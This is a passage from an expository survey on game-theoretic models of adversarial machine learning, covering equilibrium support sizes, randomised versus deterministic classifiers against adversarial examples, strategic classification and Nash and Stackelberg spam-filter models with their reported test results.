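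Dytso and colleagues bound the number of support points when the observation can take only N values. If θ lies in a closed, bounded range and must satisfy one constraint on an average, such as a maximum average cost, then some least favourable distribution has at most 2N points under mild continuity conditions. If the observation has ten possible values, 20 points are therefore enough. They warn that the least favourable distribution need not be unique and that others may not be discrete. For the bounded normal mean, it is unique.

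Larger values of m generally require a computer. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, start with equal weights on a grid of values of θ. In each round, they compute the best estimator for the current weights, simulate one observation for each grid value, and raise the weights of the values where the estimator's error was larger. They then average the weights over all rounds and prove that this average approaches the least favourable distribution as the grid becomes finer and the number of rounds grows.

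For m = 1, the method uses 141 grid values and takes three seconds to run about 63,000 rounds. For m = 3, it uses 1,301 values and takes about two hours to run 2.3 million rounds. For m between 1 and 4, the resulting estimators have a worst-case error 6% to 18% lower than that of the best linear rule, and no estimator could improve on that rule by more than 20%. However, a computed strategy can be very close to the optimum and still have the wrong support. The updates never reduce a weight to zero, so the output for m = 1 gives some weight to all 141 values, although the true distribution uses two.

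### A short list is nearly as good

An attacker who accepts slightly less than the best payoff can often manage with far fewer inputs than an exact equilibrium requires. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that each player can do nearly as well by picking at random from a short list, with repeats allowed. Against an opponent with N pure strategies, a list of

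k ≥ ln(N) / (2ε²)

entries is enough to come within ε of the value, where ε is a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table. Althöfer discovered the same result independently and published it in 1994.

Suppose the defender can choose among 2^20 (1,048,576) classifiers and ε is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 1,048,576 is 13.86, and dividing by 0.02 gives 693.1. The attacker therefore needs a list of at most 694 inputs.

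To prove this, we draw a list of 694 inputs at random from the attacker's optimal mixture. Against any classifier, the mixture earns at least the value on average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of random draws strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that, against any one classifier, the list's average payoff falls short of the value by ε or more with probability at most 1 in 1.07 million. The expected number of classifiers against which the list falls short is therefore at most 1,048,576 divided by 1.07 million, or 0.98. Since this is less than 1, at least one list must earn more than the value minus ε against every classifier.

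The required length grows slowly with the number of classifiers but quickly as the tolerance shrinks. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 69,315 inputs. But a tolerance of a tenth of the payoff range can be too loose to be useful. In the detection game with 101 rewards, the attacker's payoffs range from −120 to 100, so this tolerance is 22, almost as much as his equilibrium payoff of 23.

The length of a player's list depends on how many choices the opponent has, and this often favours the defender. Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and the defender may flag any subset of them. The defender then needs only 694 classifiers for ε = 0.1. The same formula gives the attacker a list of about 36 million inputs, which is not a useful limit because it exceeds the number of possible inputs.

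The bound is more useful to an attacker whose opponent has to use simple classifiers. Lipton and Young consider a classification task that only a large circuit can do without error, and a defender limited to circuits that can be described in at most s bits. There are about 2 to the power s such circuits, so the logarithm of their number is proportional to s. They show that if the input length n is large enough and every error-free circuit is at least 27ns bits long, then there is a list of 9s inputs such that every circuit of at most s bits misclassifies at least one sixth of the list. With s = 1,000, a list of 9,000 inputs is enough against roughly 2 to the power 1,000 classifiers.

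A more recent proof about attacks on machine-learning models relies on the same theorem. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, set up a zero-sum game in which each player's pure strategies are all the circuits up to a certain size. They use it to show that every learning task allows at least one of three things:

- a hidden watermark that a user of the model can't remove;
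- a defence that detects adversarial inputs;
- an attack that fools every model trainable with given resources and looks like ordinary data.

An equilibrium of this game may mix over exponentially many circuits, but mixing over a short list of them makes it possible to run a good approximation with limited resources.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta extended the logarithmic bound to approximate Nash equilibria of games that aren't zero-sum, such as those with a false-alarm penalty. *Small Support Equilibria in Large Games* (2013) gives another proof and a smaller bound for games with many players. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that an approximate correlated equilibrium can need on the order of (ln N)²/ε⁴ pairs of moves, and that random games with payoffs of plus or minus one need this many with high probability. Two independent lists with lengths proportional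 to ln(N)/ε² produce about that many pairs, so the lists can't in general be much shorter.

*Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* considers a player who can mix over at most k choices, such as a company that can maintain only k filters. Finding the best such commitment is computationally hard, even when a good one is known to exist. The best set of k choices can also differ greatly from the best set of k + 1, so a company can't count on building a good collection by adding one filter at a time.

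### Random games use about half their choices

These bounds don't imply that exact equilibrium supports are usually small. In the 1980s, Faris and Maier experimented with random zero-sum games where each player had n choices. Cosson and Massoulié report that the number of choices in the optimal strategies was distributed almost like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Jonasson later proved that this number lies between 0.1n and 0.9n with high probability.

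Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proves an exact formula for symmetric games, in which both players have the same choices and swapping roles swaps the payoffs. For a wide range of random payoffs, every set with an odd number of choices is equally likely to be the support, and sets with an even number have probability zero. With five choices, there are 16 sets of odd size: five with one choice, ten with three and one with all five. Their average size is 2.5, half the number of choices. With 101 choices, the chance that the optimal strategy uses fewer than 30 is about 1 in 62,000.

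A random table is a poor model of a spam filter, which usually treats similar messages alike, so the one-half figure doesn't predict how many messages a spammer needs. But it means that a small attack support has to come from something specific about the game, such as a short list of classifiers or a payoff that depends on only a few averages.

The theorems also guarantee only that some optimal strategy is small. Suppose messages 2 and 5 in the spam example each come in 1,000 versions that both filters treat identically. The spammer can still use just two messages, but he earns the same if he uses all 2,000. Brandl points out that any mixture of two equilibria of a zero-sum game is another equilibrium, so such a game has either one or infinitely many. He also cites Raghavan's (1994) theorem that if an input earns the value of the game against every optimal defence, some optimal attack uses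 it.

If the company could flag each version separately, the spammer might have to use all of them, like the attacker with many equally rewarding inputs in Dritsoula and colleagues' detection game.

Different algorithms can also suggest different supports for the same game. Adam and colleagues tested two on a game with a complicated continuous payoff. Their double oracle method starts with a few choices for each player, then repeatedly solves the resulting small game and adds each player's best response. It found a four-point strategy for the first player. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past play, seemed to approach a continuous distribution with peaks at the same four points.

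In some security games, the defender is the one who needs few choices. In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) let a defender choose at random among encryption algorithms. The attacker sees which algorithm protects his target, then picks a set of code-breaking methods within a budget. Since the attacker sees the draw, the defender has no reason to randomise except to meet limits on average computing time, memory or delay. Kouam and colleagues prove that the number of algorithms is at most the number of binding constraints, one of which is that the probabilities must add up to 1. If the only other binding constraint is a limit on delay, two algorithms are enough, while the attacker may use several methods against either one.

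### When few attack points face a widespread classifier

What the attacker sees and what we count determine whether the attack looks concentrated and the classifier spread out. In the detection game with 101 rewards, the same detection probabilities lead to four different answers.

| What the attacker sees | How the defender randomises | Inputs the attacker needs | Classifiers in the lottery | Inputs sometimes flagged |
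|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One random threshold | 78 | 78 | 77 |
| Nothing | A separate coin for each input | 78 | 2 to the power 77 | 77 |
| The probabilities | One random threshold | 1 | 78 | 77 |
| The probabilities | A separate coin for each input | 1 | 2 to the power 77 | 77 |

In a finite, nondegenerate game with simultaneous choices, the attacker always uses as many inputs as the defender uses deterministic classifiers. The claim that attacks concentrate while classifiers spread can therefore be true only in these cases:

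- **The attacker follows.** Once he knows the probabilities, he needs one input, or two if his attack has to stay a minimum distance from normal behaviour. The defender still has to spread its detection effort, because he would exploit any gap.
- **The classifier's spread refers to inputs.** If a defender randomises between two classifiers that each flag a million emails, the attacker needs at most two emails even when he can't see the probabilities.
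- **The game is degenerate or infinite.** In a degenerate game the extra classifiers may be redundant, as the separate coins are in the table. In an infinite game the imbalance can be genuine, but it can favour either side. In the bounded normal mean problem with a small range, nature needs two values of θ and the statistician needs one rule, which responds differently to every observation.

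## When randomising helps a classifier against adversarial examples

A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The attacker starts from an ordinary input of any class and may move it a short distance. He gains the same amount from every mistake he causes, whereas a spammer chooses among messages with different rewards.

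### Adversarial risk and who leads

Let h be a classifier, (x, y) an input with its correct label, and ε the furthest the attacker may move an input. The adversarial risk of h is its expected error when the attacker makes the best possible use of that freedom:

R(h) = average over (x, y) of max over x′ within ε of x of [h(x′) ≠ y],

where the bracket equals 1 if h gets x′ wrong and 0 if it doesn't. For a lottery over classifiers, the bracket becomes the probability that the realised classifier gets x′ wrong. The attacker therefore knows the lottery but not the draw. As in the customs game, randomising couldn't help the defender if he saw the draw too.

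A defender who minimises adversarial risk chooses first, and the attacker responds to that choice input by input. This makes the defender a Stackelberg leader. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, compare this with the reversed game, in which the attacker commits to a rule for moving inputs and the defender then picks the classifier that errs least on the moved inputs. Moving second can't hurt, and neither can being allowed to randomise, so the defender's lowest risks in the three cases satisfy

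attacker leads ≤ defender leads with a lottery ≤ defender leads with one classifier.

Their main theorem is that, under mild technical conditions and for any family of classifiers, the value of the game is the same whether the defender commits first to a lottery over classifiers or the attacker commits first to a distribution of moved inputs. This version of the minimax theorem applies because the expected error is linear in both the lottery and the distribution. An optimal attack always exists. An optimal lottery may not, but the defender can get as close to the value as it likes. So a defender can recover by randomising whatever it loses by committing first to a single classifier.

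### Two bad classifiers and a better mixture

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the theorem with inputs on a line. Half belong to class A and are all at 0. The other half belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left one labels inputs below −1/2 as B and the rest as A, and the right one labels inputs above 1/2 as B and the rest as A.

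Without an attack, each classifier mislabels a quarter of the inputs. The attacker can make the left classifier mislabel every input by moving class A to −1, which it labels B, and class B to 0, which it labels A. The right classifier fails in the same way, so both have an adversarial risk of 1.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them. This doesn't help with class B, because both classifiers answer A at 0. But only the left classifier misclassifies a class A input at −1, and only the right one misclassifies it at 1, so the attack on class A works half the time.

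| Defender uses | Errors on class A | Errors on class B | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Right classifier | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Fair coin between the two | 50% | 100% | 3/4 |
| "Always B" | 100% | 0% | 1/2 |

An attacker who has seen the lottery can move class A to 1 every time. In a simultaneous game, the attacker has to toss a coin between −1 and 1, because if he always chose 1, the defender would use only the left classifier and cut the risk to 1/2. His coin toss and the defender's form a Nash equilibrium with the same risk of 3/4. The attacker chooses at random between two rules for moving inputs, but the moved inputs end up at three points.

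### Allowing every classifier

The last row of the table isn't in the original example. A classifier that always answers B gets every class A input wrong and every class B input right, wherever the attacker moves them, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. An ordinary threshold rule, "answer B above −3", has the same effect because no input can get that low.

No classifier can do better, with or without randomising. The attacker can leave class A at 0 and move all of class B there, so the defender always sees the same input and is wrong half the time, whatever it answers. "Always B" and "move everything to 0" are best responses to each other, so they form a pure Nash equilibrium. The mixture helped only because the defender had just two classifiers to choose from. With every classifier available, the defender doesn't need to randomise, and the attack needs one point instead of three.

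Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for what a mixture gains. For each input, take the probability that the realised classifier is one the attacker could fool with some move. Then subtract the largest probability he can achieve with a single move. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The formula is

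risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap.

In the example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 for class A and zero for class B. The average gap is 1/4, which lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the best member's risk, so mixing a good classifier with a much worse one is rarely worthwhile.

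Another of their examples has four data points in a plane. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. But points of opposite classes in this example are more than 2ε apart, and Meunier and colleagues prove that in such cases, a rule that gives each input the class of its nearest data point has an adversarial risk of zero. Here too, the mixture partly makes up for a restriction on the classifiers, which in this case must be linear.

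### Replacing a lottery with a vote

With two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. If the randomised classifier answers B at input x with probability b(x), a deterministic classifier can answer B whenever b(x) is above a cutoff t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for at least one cutoff, the deterministic classifier's adversarial risk is no higher than the randomised one's.

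Suppose 0.7 is the highest value of b that the attacker can reach from some class A input. He fools the lottery 70% of the time. He can fool the cutoff classifier whenever t is below 0.7, so if the defender drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, the attacker would also succeed 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every input of both classes. A lottery over finitely many classifiers therefore has exactly the average risk of its cutoff classifiers, so the best of them is at least as good as the lottery.

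In the example on the line, b(x) is 1/2 on both sides and zero in the middle. A cutoff below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers B on both sides, with a risk of 1. A higher cutoff gives one that always answers A, with a risk of 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, as it should be.

These cutoff classifiers are nested, like the threshold classifiers in the detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where the defender did need to randomise. The defender doesn't need to here because, unlike in that game, all mistakes count equally and the attacker incurs no penalty for moves within reach. If the attacker can fool each of two nested classifiers separately, he can fool both with one move, so mixing them doesn't help the defender.

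For a lottery over several classifiers, the cutoff classifier is a weighted vote among them. A defender who is free to use votes can use it, but one limited to linear classifiers may be unable to, because two linear classifiers can combine into a wedge-shaped region that no linear classifier can produce. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomising over finitely many members of a family doesn't help if the family already contains all unions and intersections of its decision regions. A vote among ten networks also requires running all ten on every input, while a lottery runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, mention limited computing power as a reason for the interest in lotteries.

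*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to make a randomised classifier deterministic. The defender makes several random draws in advance and labels every input by a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. A simple majority may be the wrong cutoff. In the example on the line, an odd number of draws makes the vote match whichever of the two classifiers was drawn more often, and the risk rises from 3/4 to 1. The method is safe for inputs that the randomised classifier gets right well over half the time under attack.

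### Why an optimal attack brings the classes together

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that for two classes in Euclidean space, a pure Nash equilibrium exists if the defender can use essentially any classifier. The proof that the attack is optimal is easiest to follow using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

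Suppose the two classes are equally common. Match each class A input with a class B input. A pair costs nothing if its members are within 2ε of each other and 1 if they are further apart. Let D be the lowest average cost of any matching. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then

(1 − D)/2,

as Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, showed. If two inputs are within 2ε, the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, and neither travels further than ε. The defender then faces two identical inputs from opposite classes and must get one of them wrong. A share 1 − D of the pairs are this close, so the attacker can force errors on half that share of the inputs. A duality argument shows that some classifier, or at least a sequence of them, holds him to this.

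In the example on the line, every pair is 1 apart and the limit is 2, so D is zero and the lowest risk is 1/2. The midpoint rule moves inputs to −1/2 and 1/2, but moving everything to 0 works equally well. Both work because they put opposite classes in the same place, and the number of places can vary.

That number can be large. Suppose each class is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at −1.5 and 1.5, and ε is 0.5. A cutoff at 0 misclassifies 6.7% of unaltered inputs. If the attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class, the error rises to 15.9%. The cutoff at 0 is still the best response to the shifted inputs, and no other attack raises its error further. The cutoff and the shift are therefore also a pure equilibrium, but the shifted inputs cover the whole line. An attack can be deterministic and optimal without being concentrated on a few points.

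### When each move costs the attacker something

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They proved that their game has no pure Nash equilibrium and that a mixture of classifiers can outperform any single one. They allowed every classifier with a continuous decision function, so the result doesn't come from restricting the choice to a small family.

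The explanation is that the paper penalises the attacker for moving inputs. It subtracts a penalty from his payoff, either for each input he moves or for the distance he moves it. Without this penalty, there is an equilibrium in which he moves every input. The paper considers that equilibrium pathological because he moves even inputs that he can't get misclassified and inputs that the defender gets wrong anyway.

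In the example with normal distributions, even a tiny penalty for each input moved makes the attacker move only the 9.2% of inputs that are on the correct side of the cutoff and within 0.5 of it. He pushes these just across. The inputs that remain in the strip on each side of the cutoff are misclassified, so the defender's best response is to swap the classifier's answers there. The attacker then has a better attack, and the two never reach an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which fits a classifier to the current attack, can't produce a perfect defence. Pydi and Jog attribute their different result to the penalty.

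In the example on the line, with every classifier still allowed, suppose the attacker is charged 0.4 for each input he moves. The game stays zero-sum, so the defender's loss is its error rate minus the attacker's charge. The best single classifier is still a constant answer, with a loss of 0.5. The defender can instead randomise, answering B everywhere with probability 0.6 and otherwise answering A near 0 and B near −1 and 1.

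- A class A input that stays at 0 is misclassified with probability 0.6. Moving it to 1 makes the error certain but costs 0.4, which also leaves the attacker with 0.6.
- A class B input that stays put is always classified correctly. Moving it to 0 fools the defender with probability 0.4 and costs 0.4, so he gains nothing.

The defender's loss is therefore 0.3. The attacker can guarantee this much by moving all of class B to 0, which forces an error rate of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.2. In this equilibrium the defender randomises over two classifiers, while the attack is deterministic and ends at a single point.

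Part of the improvement could be unreal, since the defender's loss is reduced by the attacker's penalty for moving inputs. If the attacker moves class B, the defender still gets half the inputs wrong. But a defender who commits first can raise the probability of "always B" to 0.61. The attacker then strictly prefers to move nothing, and the actual error rate is 30.5%. Pinot and colleagues also recommend this kind of mixture, which combines a classifier with the best response to the attack on it.

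### Applicants who game a rule

In strategic classification, people change their own features to get a better decision, and these changes are normally costly. Suppose half the applicants for a loan are qualified and hold a certificate, the other half are unqualified but can buy one for 0.6, and a loan is worth 1 to every applicant. If the bank lends to everyone with a certificate, all the unqualified applicants buy one. If it lends to nobody, it turns away all the qualified applicants. No deterministic rule based on the certificate gets the error rate below 50%.

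If the bank instead lends to certificate holders 59% of the time, buying a certificate costs more than it returns, so nobody buys one. The bank's only mistake is then to reject 41% of qualified applicants, for an error rate of 20.5%. The advantage depends on the certificate's price. At a price of 0.1, the same approach only lowers the error rate to about 45%, and above 1 the bank can lend to every certificate holder without randomising.

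In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), Geary and Gouk studied the general problem and found that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, and is more accurate under some conditions. Applicants could still object that the bank treats equally qualified people differently by chance, and the error rate doesn't account for that objection.

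### More than two classes

The argument for replacing a lottery with a vote also fails when there are three or more classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a counterexample by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim. Such a case can arise when three equally common classes, A, B and C, are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move inputs by up to 1. The attacker can move inputs from any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but can't move inputs from all three to the same point.

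A deterministic classifier must assign each midpoint to one class. A class is safe only if both midpoints it can reach are assigned to it. If A gets both of its midpoints, B and C each lose one, so at most one class is safe and the adversarial risk is at least 2/3. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin at each midpoint to choose between the two classes that can reach it, the attacker succeeds half the time against every class, so the risk is 1/2.

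The attacker can force a risk of 1/2 without seeing the classifier by sending each input to one of its two midpoints at random. Each midpoint then receives equal numbers of inputs from two classes. The defender therefore gains from randomising even when it can use any classifier. This triangle of conflicts can't occur with two classes, because two of the three corners would belong to the same class.

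In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such cases for data at separate points. They conclude that randomisation can be crucial for robustness when there are many classes. Most image recognition involves many classes, so the two-class theorem doesn't rule out a benefit there.

### Randomised defences on images

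Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network on adversarial examples and the second on images altered to fool the first. The defender used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. The attacker repeatedly adjusted each image in the direction that increased the loss, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Under this attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, and a single adversarially trained network classified 42%. On unaltered images, the mixture did slightly worse, with 80% against 83%.

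Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain in 2021. Their mixtures of up to four networks beat one adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They also tried five networks. The version from the end of training did best against a 20-step attack, but it scored 45.3% in a stronger 100-step test, lower than the 47.6% scored by an earlier version from the same run.

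Measuring the robustness of a mixture is hard because the attacker has to find the single move that fools the largest share of its classifiers. Meunier and colleagues show that this is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so researchers rely on approximate attacks, and a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is. In the example on the line, an attack that starts from 0 and follows the slope of the average loss can get stuck there because the slopes of the two classifiers' losses cancel, even though moving either way would fool one of them.

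The 2020 figures show signs of this problem. An attacker could target only the first network. If that network was as vulnerable as the single network in the comparison, he would fool it on 58% of images. The defender uses it 80% of the time, so the attacker would cause errors on at least 46.4% of images, and the mixture's true accuracy could be at most 53.6%. The measured 55% is higher, which suggests that the attack used in the test missed some of the mixture's weaknesses.

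Later attacks confirmed the suspicion. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag argued that the usual tests made mixtures look more secure than they were. Using a stronger attack, they found these mixtures more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues accept this finding and describe the existing training methods, including those from 2020 and 2021, as inadequate. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had already broken most of the defences proposed up to then, including others that relied on randomness.

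These failures are consistent with the theorems, which concern the best possible mixture. Training two networks in sequence didn't produce that mixture. The matching penny gap suggests that a better training goal would be networks with similar risks that no single change to an image can fool at the same time.

### When the two sides use different losses

The game so far is scored by the number of mistakes the classifier makes, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. Developers can't train a network directly on this number, because a small change to the network usually leaves the number the same and so doesn't show how to improve. They instead use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, most commonly cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximises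 this loss and the defender minimises it.

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey and colleagues object to using the same surrogate loss for the attacker and the defender. A suitably scaled surrogate is never smaller than the number of mistakes, so the defender can limit mistakes by lowering it. But an attacker who raises it may not cause any mistakes.

| | Probability of correct class | Probabilities of the two wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
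|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1.08 | Correct |
| Version 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses version 1, which the network classifies correctly. This couldn't happen with two classes, because a higher cross-entropy would always mean a lower probability for the correct class relative to the other class.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead look for the input where a wrong class outscores the correct one by the largest margin. The defender still minimises the surrogate loss on the input the attacker finds. Because the two sides now have different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the theorem that lets the players swap the order of moves no longer applies. The defender is explicitly a Stackelberg leader who anticipates the attacker's choice. In experiments, networks trained this way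 were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new images falls as training continues.

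## Nash and Stackelberg models of spam filtering

A spam filter usually scores each email using a list of weights, and a spammer can change an email by a little or a lot, so both players choose from a continuous range and neither has to randomise. The spammer's gain from reaching an inbox isn't exactly the email provider's loss, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply and the order of moves can change the resulting filter.

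### Two cost functions

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study a game in which both sides choose at the same time. Each email i is a vector x_i of features, such as which words it contains, with a label y_i that is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. The defender chooses a vector of weights w and flags an email if its score, w·x_i, is positive. The attacker replaces each x_i with an altered version x̂_i. If all emails count equally, the costs in one of their main examples are:

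- for the defender, the average of log(1 + e^(−y_i w·x̂_i)), plus (ρ_D/2)‖w‖²;
- for the attacker, the average of log(1 + e^(w·x̂_i)), plus ρ_A/2 times the average of ‖x̂_i − x_i‖².

The defender's first term is large when scores have the wrong sign. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the filter from fitting the quirks of a small training sample. The attacker's first term rises with the score regardless of the label, because the attacker here stands for all senders, and no sender wants an email blocked. The last term penalises changes to emails, since spam that has lost its sales pitch is worth less to its sender.

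A made-up game with one spam email and one weight, w, shows how the two players' objectives interact. The email starts with six telltale words, and its score is w times the number x that remain after the spammer removes some. The defender wants the score to be 1 and minimizes ½(1 − score)² + ½w². The spammer minimizes the score plus one twentieth of the square of the number of words removed. The defender's best weight for a given x is x/(x² + 1). The spammer's best response to a given w is to leave 6 − 10w words, treating words as divisible.

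### Convexity instead of mixing

The customs inspector had to randomise because he had no intermediate option between the port and the road. A defender with a convex cost can use a weight between two others instead of randomising, just as the statistician estimating a bounded normal mean can use an intermediate estimate. Likewise, a spammer with a convex cost can choose an alteration between two others.

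Brückner and colleagues prove that a pure Nash equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola), and each player's options form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each player then has exactly one best response to each choice the other can make, and it changes continuously with that choice. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other.

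The number of misclassified emails isn't convex in the weights, so the paper replaces it with a smooth loss like the logarithms above. The guarantee applies to the game with this loss, and a game scored by the number of misclassified emails may have no pure equilibrium.

### When the players expect different equilibria

The game with six words has three Nash equilibria. The weight is 0.3 with three words left, 0.4 with two, or 0.5 with one. The table lists the defender's cost first and the spammer's second when each player uses its strategy from either the 0.3 or the 0.5 equilibrium.

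| | Spammer leaves 3 words | Spammer leaves 1 word |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.3 | 0.05, 1.35 | 0.29, 1.55 |
| Weight 0.5 | 0.25, 1.95 | 0.25, 1.75 |

A defender who sets the weight at 0.3 expects a loss of 0.05. If the spammer is following the other equilibrium and leaves only one word, the defender's loss is 0.29, because the filter gives the email a score of just 0.3. In the opposite mismatch, the spammer's loss is 1.95 instead of the 1.35 he expected. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, whichever equilibrium the opponent has in mind, but that guarantee doesn't hold here. Brückner and colleagues warn that a mismatch can cause arbitrarily large losses for both sides.

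The game is guaranteed to have only one equilibrium if the two losses have the same curvature, the penalties are strong enough, and either both players give each email the same importance or the penalty for altering one email doesn't depend on changes to the others. For the logistic costs above, the penalties are strong enough when ρ_D × ρ_A is at least 1. Strong penalties make each side react less to the other. In the example with six words, if the spammer's penalty for removing words is ten times as large, only one equilibrium remains, with a weight of about 0.17.

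Brückner and Scheffer published a uniqueness theorem in 2009, but the following year Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, which assumed that the sum of two matrices has a certain stability property whenever both matrices do. This isn't true in general. The 2011 paper corrects the theorem and tests the new condition by running two algorithms from different starting points on real email. The runs always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product of the penalties was as little as a quarter of what the condition requires. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

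### The defender commits first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that a defender may be ill-advised to play a Nash strategy. It is the best choice only if the equilibrium is unique, the spammer also plays it, and he knows nothing about the filter when he writes his emails. A spammer who can send test messages to the filter violates the last condition. They therefore make the defender the leader, who solves a two-level problem:

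minimise over w the largest value of the defender's cost over all X̂ in B(w),

where X̂ is the whole set of altered emails and B(w) contains the alterations that cost the attacker least when the weights are w. Taking the largest value means that the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

Two-level problems are NP-hard even when all the costs and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid much of the difficulty by letting the attacker move an email to any point in the feature space. Together with a convex loss and the squared-distance penalty, this gives him exactly one best response, so there are no ties to break. He moves each email to x̂_i = x_i + τ_i w, where τ_i is negative, so the email moves in the opposite direction to the weight vector and its score falls. With equally important emails, τ_i solves

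τ_i = −(1/ρ_A) × ℓ_A′(w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖²),

where ℓ_A′ is the slope of the attacker's loss at the new score. The defender can therefore replace the attacker's problem with one equation per email and give the result to standard optimisation software. The combined problem isn't convex, so the software may stop at a local optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) finds the global optimum in a special case where the defender fits a linear predictor by least squares.

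In the game with six words, the spammer responds to a weight w by leaving 6 − 10w words, so a defender who leads minimises ½(1 − w(6 − 10w))² + ½w². The best weight is about 0.23, and the spammer leaves 3.7 words. The defender's loss is 0.038, compared with 0.05 at the Nash equilibrium with the lowest loss. The leading defender relies less on the words because they know that a higher weight will make the spammer delete more of them.

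Some Stackelberg filters are familiar classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to leave a margin between its boundary and the examples on either side. If the attacker's loss is the score and the defender uses the usual SVM loss, the Stackelberg filter is an SVM with a wider margin on the spam side. The extra margin allows for spammers moving their messages towards the boundary. As the penalty for altering messages grows, the two margins become equal and the filter becomes an ordinary SVM.

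### How the filters did on later email

Both 2011 papers test their filters on the same four collections:

- 169,612 emails from an email provider, from 2007 to 2010;
- 128,117 from public mailing lists and a spam trap, from 1999 to 2006;
- 108,178 newsletters, spam and other emails of the researchers' own, from 2005 to 2010;
- 75,496 from a public benchmark, TREC 2007, which covers about three months.

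The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection, and repeated this with 20 samples. They split the later emails into 20 blocks by date. For each block they computed the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. This gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table counts a difference as a win or loss only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

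| Paper | Comparison | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brückner and colleagues | Nash logistic regression against ordinary logistic regression | 59 | 5 | 16 |
| Brückner and colleagues | Nash SVM against ordinary SVM | 65 | 2 | 13 |
| Brückner and colleagues | Nash SVM against a filter trained to withstand word deletion | 24 | 3 | 53 |
| Brückner and Scheffer | Stackelberg filter, logistic attacker, against ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
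| Brückner and Scheffer | Stackelberg filter, logistic attacker, against Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Brückner and Scheffer | Stackelberg filter, linear attacker, against Nash logistic regression | 17 | 33 | 30 |
| Brückner and Scheffer | Stackelberg filter, worst-case attacker, against Nash logistic regression | 2 | 57 | 21 |

Filters built to anticipate an attack usually did better than ordinary ones, except on TREC 2007, where most methods did about equally well, probably because spam changed little in three months. The order of moves made almost no difference when the Stackelberg attacker had a logistic loss. The attacker's assumed goal mattered much more. The filter built against the worst-case attacker in the last row, who wants to do the defender as much harm as possible, did worse than the Nash filter in 57 of 80 comparisons.

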